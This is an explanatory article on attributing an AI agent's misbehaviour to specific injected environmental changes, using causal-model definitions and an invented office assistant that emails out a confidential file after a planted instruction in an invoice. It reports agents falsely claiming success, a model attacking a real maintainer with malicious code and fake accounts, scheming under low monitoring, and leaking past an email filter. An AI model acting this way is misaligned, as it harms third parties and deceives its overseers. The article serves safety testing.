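# Finding which environmental change caused an AI agent to misbehave

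## The question, and an example with five injected changes

Perturbation attribution is the task of finding which change in an AI agent's environment caused the agent to misbehave. It arises mostly in safety testing, where testers deliberately change the environment, often in several ways at once. When the agent then does something harmful, the testers have to determine which change, or which combination of changes, was responsible. The methods come from software debugging, the statistics of designed experiments and the theory of causation.

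### Agents, trajectories and outcome checks

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop with a set of tools. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to search a mailbox, send an email or query a database. The model reads its task, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call, repeating this until it stops. Ordinary software called a harness runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that any test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together.

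A trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is a step-by-step record of everything the agent saw and did in one run. Model outputs vary, so two runs of the same task can produce different trajectories, and an agent that passed once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed.

An outcome check, a rule or scorer that the tester fixes in advance, determines whether a run counts as misbehavior. A good check looks at the state of the world after the run. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent announces "Your flight has been booked", and the check should inspect the reservations database. The agent's own account is a poor substitute. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 models on tasks in nine simulated apps. In failed runs, the agents claimed success in their closing messages 81% of the time on average, and 88% when problems had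 been planted in the environment.

### Why testers change the environment, several things at a time

A perturbation, or injected change, is a change that the tester deliberately makes to the agent's environment and can switch on or off. A clean run is a run of the same task with every perturbation off. Testers inject faults because waiting for them to occur is impractical. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce by watching a live system.

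The simplest perturbations are technical faults, and two test suites illustrate their range. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests tool-using agents by injecting timeouts, dropped connections, rate limits, partial, stale or empty responses, and unannounced changes of data format. It also rewords the task and adds distractions, and some runs combine these changes with the faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP-Injector, which sits between the agent and its tools and produces six kinds of fault: a small error in the output, a wrong output, an output of the wrong type, an explicit error, a delay, and a silent hang. Each can be permanent, temporary or intermittent. Iannillo and colleagues based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads in public code repositories, and under that mix their agents' average task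 score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

Other perturbations leave the tools working but corrupt what the agent reads. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions an outdated policy document that leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund the current rules forbid. Bad data can do more damage than broken tools, perhaps because nothing signals an error. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed about nine in ten tests with tool-execution faults but slightly under half of those with data-quality faults. Another perturbation is a planted instruction, which is text in a record or web page that tells the agent to do something its user never asked for.

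Pressures and incentives form a looser group, with examples such as a warning that a newer model will replace the agent if it misses its target, or a hint that nobody is watching. *SchemeArena* (2026) treats such conditions as separate factors in a test of scheming and examines, among other things, whether agents scheme less when they know they are monitored. The pressure need not involve an attacker or a threat. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) adds more constraints to travel-planning tasks to see whether ordinary difficulties are enough to change an agent's safety behavior.

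Switching on several changes together is more realistic, since a deployed agent may meet a flaky tool and a suspicious email in the same afternoon. It also saves runs. Five on-off changes have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024, and a single run with everything on is a quick way to learn whether there is anything to investigate. Finally, some failures appear only in combination. The scenarios in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) deliberately combined ambiguity, pressure to be useful and the authority to act, and they produced violations that never appeared in the plain chatbot baseline. The drawback is that when an agent fails under five changes, each of the five is at first a possible cause.

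### Three questions about a failed run

Diagnosing a failed run involves questions that are easy to confuse. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) separates them roughly as follows: did the agent fail, why did it fail, and when did failure become inevitable?

The outcome check determines whether the agent misbehaved. Step attribution finds the point where the run went wrong, and most published work on "failure attribution" is about this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. When several agents work as a team, step attribution also identifies the agent that took that step. Perturbation attribution identifies which changes in the agent's environment caused the misbehavior.

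Finding the step where an agent went wrong is useful, but it may not reveal which environmental change caused the error. Suppose the agent attached the wrong file at step 14. We still don't know whether it would have done so without the strange invoice at step 3. Sometimes there is no faulty step. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes an agent that issues a refund without any explicit error in the run, because a stored memory of high scores for past refunds has overridden the customer's actual query. The refund step is easy to locate, but somebody has to fix the memory to correct the behavior.

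The cause of an agent's misbehavior matters for safety work because it determines the remedy, how serious the finding is, and what to expect in real use. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation when an agent built on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Several permissive conditions held at once. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests run with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. The model's reasoning also included a statement that the people it was targeting were simulated.

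If that mistake had caused the attack, making it clear who was real would have fixed the problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by editing the summary from which the model resumed its work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the run continue against simulated tools. The model went on attacking in every sample. When they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK on top of the 16 edits, it still attacked in 3 samples out of 25. Clarifying who was real would therefore have failed as a fix, and the incident looks much worse than a misunderstanding. This also makes it hard to argue that deployment is safe because targets there are obviously real. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the same model tried to deliver a malicious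 payload to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs.

### The office assistant

The rest of the discussion uses one invented case, small enough to work out by hand. A company tests an office assistant on a routine task, processing supplier invoices. The assistant is an agent with access to email, shared files and a few internal tools. During the run, it sends a confidential file to an address outside the company. The outcome check, a search of the outgoing mail for that file, is positive.

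Five perturbations were active:

- **A**: an instruction hidden in an invoice, telling whoever processes it to send the file to the outside address.
- **B**: a permission-check tool that times out.
- **C**: an outdated policy document that allows outside sharing.
- **D**: a note that the logs will not be reviewed this week.
- **E**: a long, irrelevant email thread.

A finished transcript cannot by itself distinguish a cause of the misbehavior from something that merely happened alongside it, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) emphasizes. Someone reading this trajectory could make a persuasive case against almost any of the five changes, and especially against D. The agent opened the invoice, the permission check failed, the policy seemed to allow sharing, and a few steps earlier the agent had learned that nobody would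 look at the logs.

The agent misbehaves exactly when A is present together with B or C, or both, but the tester does not know this rule. In logical notation, it is A ∧ (B ∨ C). The hidden instruction suggests sending the file, and the agent does so only if the safeguard that would stop it is not working or the written policy appears to permit it. D and E have no effect. Of the 32 combinations, 12 lead to misbehavior.

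Real agents are less predictable, so there is also a random version in which the agent misbehaves in 80% of runs when the condition holds and 5% when it does not.

For simplicity, every change that is switched on in the example reaches the agent. In practice, changes often don't, because the agent chooses what to open. The planted text that Lia and Dipta used reached the agent in only 56% of the runs that carried it. Even when a fault does reach the agent, what the agent knows about it can differ between runs. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that silently drops a flight change while reporting success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the change went through and only afterwards reads the unaltered reservation. In another, it reads the reservation first and then makes the same false claim. Both runs have the same injected fault and the same outcome,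 but the second is plainly more worrying because the agent had already seen evidence that its claim was false.

### Testing the changes one at a time

The obvious experiment is to rerun the agent five times, each time removing a different one of the five changes from the failing setup. The alternative is to start from the clean setup and add one change at a time. The table shows the results of both under the hidden rule.

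| Changes switched on | Fixed rule | Random version |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (the original run) | misbehaves | 80% |
| B, C, D, E (A removed) | behaves | 5% |
| A, C, D, E (B removed) | misbehaves | 80% |
| A, B, D, E (C removed) | misbehaves | 80% |
| A, B, C, E (D removed) | misbehaves | 80% |
| A, B, C, D (E removed) | misbehaves | 80% |
| None (clean run) | behaves | 5% |
| Any one of the five alone | behaves | 5% |

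Removing the changes one at a time implicates only A. Removing either B or C makes no difference because the other is still there, so both look as harmless as the email thread. Adding the changes one at a time implicates none of them. A has no effect without B or C, and B and C have no instruction to let through without A. A tester who ran only the additions would report that all five changes are safe, even though the agent emailed out the file when all five were present.

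More runs don't fix this problem, because the percentages in the last column are the true rates, which a tester would approach after thousands of repetitions, and they show the same pattern. Too few runs make it worse. With one run per removal in the random version, there is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one of the four runs without B, C, D or E comes out clean by luck, and the tester then blames a change whose removal had no effect. With one run per addition, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that the agent misbehaves by chance in at least one of the five runs.

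Blocking A stops the leak, but A is the one ingredient the company does not control, because outsiders write the invoices. The company does control the permission tool and the policy document, and repairing both would also stop the leak. One-at-a-time removal misses that option because neither repair stops the leak on its own.

The forecast would also be wrong. Suppose that in ordinary use the permission check times out in 2% of tasks and the old policy is present in 5%, independently of each other. Under the fixed rule, the conditions a hidden instruction needs to take effect are then present in about 7% of the tasks that contain one. Someone who believed that A was sufficient would estimate 100%, roughly fourteen times too high, and someone relying on the additions would estimate zero.

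Much current testing changes one thing at a time. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, each perturbed task alters exactly one of the agent's inputs, so any difference from the clean version can be attributed to that input. This is a sensible way to measure single effects, but the office assistant would pass such a test.

It is harder to say how often real agents behave like the office assistant. The best evidence comes from Lia and Dipta, who ran each task without hazards, with each of up to four hazards alone, and with all of them together. The hazards were an instruction from someone with no authority over the task, text planted in a record, a request to make changes in an app outside the task, and a failed write that left its result unclear. The drops in average pass rate from the four hazards tested alone add up to 67.3 percentage points, but the combined hazards lowered it by only 38.2 points,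 which suggests that they often break the same tasks. Lia and Dipta attribute a type of failure in the combined run to a hazard if it is the only one that also produces that failure alone. By this rule, about 60% of the failures in the combined runs were attributed to one hazard, while 21.1% appeared under more than one hazard tested alone and 18.9% appeared under none.

The 18.9% is probably too high as a measure of true combination effects. Lia and Dipta call it an upper bound, and because the rule compares single attempts, a failure can be missing from a one-hazard run by chance. The 21.1% has a different weakness. The rule ignores the clean run, where unfounded claims of success appeared 27% of the time, so some of these failures may not have been caused by any hazard. Even if both figures were lowered substantially, one-at-a-time testing would misassign a fair number of cases. Applied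 to the fixed version of the office assistant, the rule would correctly classify the leak as an interaction, since no single change produces it, but would not identify which of the five changes were involved.

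## What it means for a change to be the cause

Removing the five changes one at a time implicated only A, and adding them one at a time implicated nothing. Whether these results are mistakes depends on what the tester means by "cause". Philosophers and computer scientists have produced several exact definitions, which give different answers about B and C even though, in this invented case, we know everything about how the agent behaves. More reruns can't settle which definition to use, so the tester has to choose one. They have to choose before running anything, because each definition requires different reruns and a tester who chooses afterwards can pick whichever one rules out the component they would rather not repair.

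*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of causal claim. Type causality covers general statements, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", while actual causality concerns particular events, such as whether one man's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer. Asking which change caused a particular leak is a question about actual causality. A tester can know whether tool timeouts make leaks more likely, which is a question about type causality, without knowing what happened in any given run.

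### The but-for test

In the eighteenth century David Hume defined a cause partly by what would have happened without it: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) quotes this passage and then explains what is wrong with it. Modern versions of the idea date from the philosopher David Lewis's work in 1973, and lawyers call it the but-for test because it asks whether the event would have happened but for the cause. To apply it to an injected change, the tester switches that change off, lets everything else run its course and looks at the outcome check.

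A passes the but-for test, since without the hidden instruction the file stays inside the company. D and E fail, as they should. B and C also fail, because the outcome is overdetermined. Given the hidden instruction, either B or C would have been enough for the file to leave the company, so removing just one changes nothing. Taken literally, the test puts a broken permission check in the same class as an irrelevant email thread.

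Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, measured how overdetermination affects single repairs in a simulated payment system where messages between the bank, the ledger and the payment processor can go missing or arrive late. Sharma took cases that a payment-handling program solved cleanly, planted known faults, confirmed that the program now lost money, and added harmless faults as distractors. In 70 of these episodes, Sharma planted two faults, each sufficient alone to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time identified a true cause in none of the 70, while searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss succeeded in all of them. Each repair needed only one replay because the programs were deterministic and no language model took part. Overdetermination was much rarer when the simulator generated its own faults, with every single-message repair scoring zero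 in 5.6% of the episodes with infrastructure losses.

The obvious fix is to apply the test to sets of changes. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, state it this way: a set is a but-for cause if changing all its members would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller part of the set would have done so. The office assistant's leak then has two but-for causes, {A} and {B, C}. (The smallest sets that still *produce* the leak are {A, B} and {A, C}, which answer a different question and need their own search.)

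Tools for diagnosing agents often use the simple test. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites Halpern and Pearl's more elaborate account as its inspiration, but under its rule a step is responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. Applying this rule to single changes in the office assistant's environment would find A but miss B and C.

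### Structural causal models

Computer scientists usually state the more elaborate definitions in terms of a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. The equations determine the value of each endogenous variable from the values of other variables. The exogenous variables are set outside the model and describe the background that the modeler takes for granted. A full setting of the exogenous variables is called a context, and in a model without feedback loops each context yields exactly one outcome.

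For the office assistant, the context contains the tester's switches, the task, and everything about the agent that stays the same. The endogenous variables are A to E, each 1 if the change is present and 0 if absent, and L, which is 1 if the file leaks. The equation for L is L = A ∧ (B ∨ C). An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and recomputes the variables that depend on it. For example, setting B to 0 gives L = A ∧ C, which still equals 1 in the context of the original run.

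*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses a causal model to define causation. This looks circular, but Halpern and Pearl reply that they aren't trying to reduce causation to something else. The model's equations contain general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start fires. The definition is a way to work out from that knowledge what caused one particular fire.

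A model can identify only the causes it has variables for, which is an argument against relying on step attribution here. Sharma also tried a method that intervened only on the agent's steps. In every episode where the infrastructure was at fault, the method identified one of the agent's steps as the cause. In total, it attributed $114,383.40 of infrastructure losses to the agent's decisions. As Sharma points out, the misidentification was predictable without an experiment because the method had no variable for a lost message, so the experiment measured only the cost.

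### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it in 2015. All three versions have the same outline. Some variables X having the values x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

1. Factuality: X really had the values x, and the outcome really occurred.
2. Counterfactual dependence under a contingency: with certain other variables held at suitable values, giving X different values would have prevented the outcome.
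3. Minimality: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The minimality condition removes irrelevant parts of a proposed cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire. The versions differ in which contingencies the tester may imagine when checking for counterfactual dependence.

The original version allows contingencies that never happened. It divides the endogenous variables into a group Z, which contains X and the variables through which X acts, and a group W with the rest. There must be alternative values x′ for X and a setting w for W such that:

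- (a) with X = x′ and W = w, the outcome does not occur;
- (b) with X = x and W = w, the outcome does occur, even if any of the variables in Z go back to their actual values.

The original version of part (b), which guards against contingencies that interfere with the causal process itself, turned out to be too weak. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. Under the original version, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death, because the prisoner's life would depend on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. The updated version requires (b) to hold even when only some of the variables in W take their imagined values. If only the third man's action is changed, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded, so loading it no longer counts as a cause.

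In Halpern's modified version, which is simpler, the tester may freeze other variables only at their actual values. Part (b) then holds automatically, so the definition no longer needs it.

B, the permission check that timed out, is a cause under the original version. That version lets the tester imagine C switched off, and the file then leaks if B is present but not if B is absent. By the same reasoning, C is also a cause. Both remain causes under the updated version, whose stricter condition is met because the file still leaks when C is put back. Under the modified version, C must stay at its actual value of 1, so removing B does not prevent the leak, and neither B nor C is a cause alone. Removing both prevents the leak and removing only one does not, so B and C together are one cause, and each is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". A is a but-for cause, and Halpern proves that every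 but-for cause is a cause under all three versions.

Halpern also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones, but not the reverse, so the modified definition is stricter. Whether stricter is better is partly a matter of taste. Most people would call the broken permission check "a cause" of the leak, and Halpern concedes that this may count in favor of the older definitions. But the modified definition distinguishes two changes that were both necessary from two changes that were each enough, which somebody planning a repair needs to know.

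The older versions call A, B and C all causes without distinguishing between them. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. In an election won 11–0, five votes must switch before any one voter's choice becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The leak already depends on A, so A has a responsibility of 1. It depends on B after one change, switching off C, so B has a responsibility of 1/2, and C gets 1/2 in the same way.

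| Change | But-for test | Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hidden instruction) | cause | cause | cause | 1 |
| B (permission check times out) | not a cause | cause | part of a cause, with C | 1/2 |
| C (outdated policy) | not a cause | cause | part of a cause, with B | 1/2 |
| D (note about logs) | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | 0 |
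| E (email thread) | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | 0 |

The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame. Shapley values are used to divide an effect into parts that sum to the whole. The degrees also don't measure moral fault, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out.

### When one instruction gets there first

Suppose a shared document that the agent opens near the end of the task contains another hidden instruction, F, to send the same file to the same address. The agent follows A. When it reaches F, it has already sent the file, so it does nothing more. If it had not followed A, it would have followed F.

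This is called preemption. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Intuitively, Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not, yet her throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken even if she hadn't thrown. A now fails the test in the same way, because F causes the leak when A is switched off.

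In a different run, both instructions are in the same invoice, and the agent reads both before sending the file once in response to the pair. This is overdetermination, and there is no reason to treat A and F differently. Yet this run and the previous one follow the same rule, L = (A ∨ F) ∧ (B ∨ C). There are now 64 on-off combinations, and the tester could run each a thousand times without finding a difference between the two cases. Halpern and Pearl make the same point about a model containing only the two throws and the bottle, in which the children play symmetric roles and both throws count as causes. With only on-off variables, A and F are each a cause of the leak under the older versions, and they are jointly a cause under the modified one.

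To tell the cases apart, the model needs variables from inside the run. Let SA be 1 if the agent sends the file in response to A, and SF be 1 if it sends the file in response to F. Then:

- SA = A ∧ (B ∨ C)
- SF = F ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ ¬SA
- L = SA ∨ SF

In the actual run, SA was 1 and SF was 0. The modified definition lets the tester freeze SF at 0, and removing A then prevents the leak, so A is a cause. Removing F does not prevent the leak, whichever variables the tester freezes, because SA remains 1. F is therefore not even part of a cause. Under the older versions of the definition, too, A is a cause and F is not.

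The trajectory supplies these variables, sometimes very reliably. If the log shows that the agent opened the document containing F only after making the call that sent the email, F can't have prompted the call. If the agent had read both instructions before acting, the order of events wouldn't show which one it was following, and the tester would need other evidence.

Describing the outcome more finely makes A pass the but-for test, but it also makes anything that shifts the timing pass. If the outcome is "the file leaves at step 14" instead of "the file leaves", A passes because, without it, F would have caused a later leak. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that burns in June and would have burned in May without heavy rain in April. In their analysis, the rain is a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire. Likewise, if the long email thread E delays the agent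 by three steps, E becomes a cause of the leak *at step 14*, and a tester whose outcome check includes the step number will blame it.

Preemption also means that removing the cause may not stop the misbehavior. A caused this leak, but blocking A alone would only have changed which instruction the agent followed. To find out what to repair, a tester should look for sets whose joint removal stops the misbehavior, here {A, F} or {B, C}. Finding out what the agent was responding to requires the variables from inside the run.

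### Dependence on the chosen variables

Since adding two variables cleared F, it is reasonable to ask whether a tester could keep adding variables until the test blames the factor they prefer. Halpern and Pearl accept that the verdict depends on the model. In one of their examples, someone throws a railway switch that sends a train down one track instead of another, and the tracks rejoin further on. Throwing the switch does not cause the train's arrival if the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, but under the original definition it does if each track has its own variable. They defend the difference by arguing that separate variables represent the tracks as independent mechanisms, either of which could fail.

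The same treatment works for the office assistant, even without F. Suppose the assistant consults the policy document only when the permission check refuses a request. The check timed out, so the assistant never used the old policy. We can represent this by adding a variable P that is 1 only when the agent relies on the policy, with P = C ∧ ¬B and L = A ∧ (B ∨ P). The table of on-off results stays the same. But P was 0 in the actual run, and if we hold it at 0, removing B prevents the leak. B is now a cause by itself under the modified definition, and C isn't part of any cause. Halpern gets the same result for a forest fire with lightning and a dropped match. He regards it as an advantage, because a modeler who includes such a variable evidently cares how the fire came about.

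There is a firmer defense for agents, because we can check against the trajectory whether the assistant consults the policy only after a refusal. If the log shows that the agent opened and quoted the policy before sending the file, P is the wrong variable. The main danger is variables that nobody can check, such as what the agent was "really" responding to.

### Contingencies that could not happen

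Another complaint is that the definitions rely on far-fetched contingencies. In the clean run, every change is off and no file leaks. The older versions still count the working permission check as a cause of the file staying inside, because the check would make the difference if a hidden instruction were present. Most people would say there was nothing to stop. In Halpern's version of the puzzle, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned. Under his modified definition, the antidote is not a cause of survival by itself, but it is part of a cause together with the absence of poison.

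*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) argues that structural equations alone are not enough to determine causes, and adds a theory of what is normal. In Halpern's later work with Christopher Hitchcock, a contingency counts only if the imagined world is at least as normal as the actual one. A world with both a planted instruction and a broken permission check is less normal than a clean run, so the check does not count as a cause of the clean run's good outcome. This seems right, and it helps us avoid crediting a safeguard for a run in which nothing tested it.

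Taking normality into account can also rule out causes that the tester wants to keep. In the case with two instructions, A is a cause under the modified definition only because the tester holds SF at 0, which means imagining an agent that has no working safeguard but ignores a live instruction. A tester who ranks that scenario as less normal than the actual run can no longer conclude that A caused the leak.

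The difficulty is worse when agents react to what they see. Triantafyllou and colleagues study this in Dec-POMDPs (decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes), a standard way to model several agents acting over time, each with only partial knowledge of the situation. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because if the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have seen that and poisoned the water instead. Similarly, suppose a company filters outgoing email, and an agent trying to leak a file notices this and uses a public link. If the agent's choice is held fixed, a filter on links would have stopped the leak, so the decision to filter email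 counts as a cause.

Ranking worlds by normality doesn't help here. If worlds where both the poison and the antidote are present count as abnormal, the bodyguard's choice is no longer a cause, but neither is the assassin's, leaving no cause at all.

The paper's own definition divides a but-for set of actions into a cause and a contingency. The division depends on each agent's information state, which is whatever the agent bases its next decision on. An action is part of the cause if the agent's information state at that point is the same in the actual and imagined runs, and part of the contingency if it differs. The assassin's action is a but-for cause on its own, so minimality removes the bodyguard's action. The definition also handles an assassin who poisons the water early but would have poisoned it later if it were still clean. The early poisoning is the cause, and not poisoning the water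 later is only a contingency. This case has the same structure as A and F.

These problems also occur outside invented stories. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated the card game Goofspiel with 12 actions per game. In most games, at least two actions were parts of causes under the modified definition even though the player's information state had changed. Under the but-for test, at least three were. Correcting the verdicts changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method. Their definition covers only actions, so it can't be applied directly to a timed-out tool or an old document. But there is still reason to be suspicious of any verdict that holds fixed what the agent did while changing what it had seen.

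### Rival definitions

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, under which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. The hidden instruction (A) and the broken permission check (B) together guarantee the leak, but neither does alone, so both qualify. A and C form another such set, so C qualifies too. D and E never qualify, because any sufficient set that contains them remains sufficient without them. For the original five changes, NESS agrees with the older Halpern-Pearl versions.

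NESS goes wrong in a run where F is present and A is not. The agent obeys F, and NESS, applied along the chain of steps, identifies the *absence* of A as a cause of the leak, since F took effect only because the agent had not already sent the file. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) calls the equivalent result for two assassins absurd and adds a condition. Under its Counterfactual NESS definition, a candidate is a cause only if some alternative value of it would not have brought about the outcome along the same path or any part of it. If A had been present, it would have caused the leak along part of that path, so the new definition does not count its absence as a cause.

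Beckers also gives a counterexample to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. In a variant of the prisoner example, the third man shoots *because* the second did not. The loaded gun still plays no role in the death. Yet the prisoner would have lived if the gun had been empty and the second man had pulled the trigger, and neither change alone would have saved him. Loading the gun is therefore part of a cause under the modified definition, but not under Beckers's.

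Some researchers abandon structural equations. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, object that the equations handle time poorly and don't distinguish actions from effects. They instead take an ordered history of actions, remove its start, discard later actions that are no longer possible, and check whether the effect still occurs. In Khan and colleagues' account, the primary cause is the action that made the effect true from then on. For the leak, that is the call that sent the email. This is a sensible answer for step attribution, but it doesn't help with B and C.

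Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. A tester can therefore publish the on-off results and the relevant parts of the trajectory with the verdict, so that readers who prefer another definition can apply it to the same facts.

### Agents that act partly at random

Agents generally aren't deterministic, so representing them with deterministic structural equations requires putting the randomness in the context. The agent's choice then becomes a fixed function of what it has read and a hidden random draw. The counterfactual run keeps the same draw and changes one thing. However, Triantafyllou and colleagues note that different functions can fit the same observed behavior perfectly and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular run.

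The random version of the office assistant, with leak rates of 80% and 5%, is enough to demonstrate this. Suppose the original run leaked. The chance that removing one change would have prevented *that* leak depends on how its random draw relates to the draw in the altered run:

| Assumption about the random draw | Removing A would have prevented the leak | Removing D would have prevented the leak |
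|---|---|---|
| Same draw, with low values favoring a leak in both runs | 93.75% | 0% |
| Fresh, independent draw | 95% | 20% |
| Same draw, with low values favoring a leak originally and high values in the altered run | 100% | 25% |

All three assumptions fit the same leak rates, so we can't tell which is right from ordinary reruns, however many we do. The answer for A barely changes from one assumption to another. For D, whose removal leaves the rate at 80%, the answer ranges from zero to one in four, and removing B or C alone gives the same figures.

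Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, finds the same problem when attributing outcomes to steps in a four-step chain where two steps cannot affect the outcome. When later steps draw fresh random numbers, one of these inert steps has exactly the same measured effect as the step that decides the result. Reusing the original random numbers reduces the inert steps' measured effects to exactly zero. But the decisive step's measured effect is also zero in about one run in ten, because its direct influence and its influence through a later step cancel. A zero in a single run therefore doesn't prove that a step had no influence.

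Reusing the random numbers is also hard with a language model, because the same numbers stop producing the same words once the two texts diverge. The tester also doesn't always want the same words. *Token-level* methods, which carry the original random draw over to each piece of text, make the agent's original choice more likely in the altered situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the actions are numbered and these methods favor the original number even though a lion is now approaching. It proposes reasoning about the meaning of an action instead of its wording.

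The usual solution is to make a claim about rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) redraws a step many times under the same policy and reports how the distribution of outcomes shifts. For injected changes, a claim like "with A present the leak rate is 80%, and without it 5%" requires no assumption about hidden draws, only enough runs to estimate both rates. It is weaker than "A caused this leak", but it is usually the claim the evidence can support. It doesn't resolve overdetermination, since removing B or C alone still leaves the rate at 80%.

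### The cost of checking

Checking for causes can take a lot of computation even with a complete model. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. A proposed contingency is quick to verify, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is harder for sets of variables (D₁ᴾ-complete) because the checker must also show that no smaller set would suffice. It is harder still under the older definitions, Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the original and D₂ᴾ-complete for the updated one.

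In practice this is rarely an obstacle. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) translates the modified definition into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. This method checked models with more than 4,000 variables in under five seconds, while earlier brute-force methods had handled fewer than 30 variables. It requires on-off variables and no feedback loops, and the office assistant meets both conditions.

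It also requires the equations, which nobody has for a real agent, so the tester must discover a rule like A ∧ (B ∨ C) by rerunning the agent with some of the changes removed.

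## Replaying the run with a change removed

A counterfactual replay reruns the agent with one thing altered to see whether the outcome changes. The approach goes back at least to 2021, when Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues used a simulator that could rewind a small grid world, change something in it and let the agent continue (*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*). Two of their agents found a reward in a maze equally well, and the difference between them showed only when the experimenters moved the reward.

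### The procedure

When an agent fails under several injected changes, the tester records the failed run, confirms that each change reached the agent, and reproduces the failure. The tester then switches one change off, runs the agent again, and compares the outcomes.

Replaying a run requires more than a log of the agent's messages. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for debugging teams of agents. The researchers couldn't use the failure logs from earlier benchmarks because those contained only messages, so they ran the tasks again and saved the state at every step, including each model's context and a web-browsing agent's history.

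The record should also mark where each change took effect. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that labels the affected tool call, message or model call with the type of fault and the rule that triggered it. The labeled item keeps its usual place in the record, so a tester can line up a clean run with a faulty one. Even a tiny fault can make the two runs very different. In ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, delaying one message by one second lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average. The median was only 6.6 seconds, so a few runs account for most of that average, and ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the increase.

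The tester next checks whether each change reached the agent. If the agent never opened the old policy document, C can't have influenced it, and the tester can skip that replay. Delivery is easy to guarantee when the fault is in the response to a call the agent is already making. In the tests for *AgentCheck*, every injected fault took effect. Text planted in a file may never reach the agent, because the agent may not open the file.

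Every replay needs its own delivery check. Suppose the tester switches off E, the long email thread, and the agent happens to start with other invoices and runs out of steps before it reaches the one containing A. No file leaks, and the tester wrongly blames E. It is safer to report the leak rate both over all runs and over only the runs in which A arrived. Discarding the other runs could hide the effect of a change that matters because it leads the agent to open something.

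The tester then repeats the run with all five changes on. If the failure rarely recurs, removing a change can't lower the failure rate much. *Before the Fall* replayed 25 failed runs of small local models on office tasks and compared the chance of failure from partway through with the chance from the initial state. Seven runs were unstable under replay. In five more, the agent was already likely to fail from the initial state. In the other 13, something during the run raised the chance of failure.

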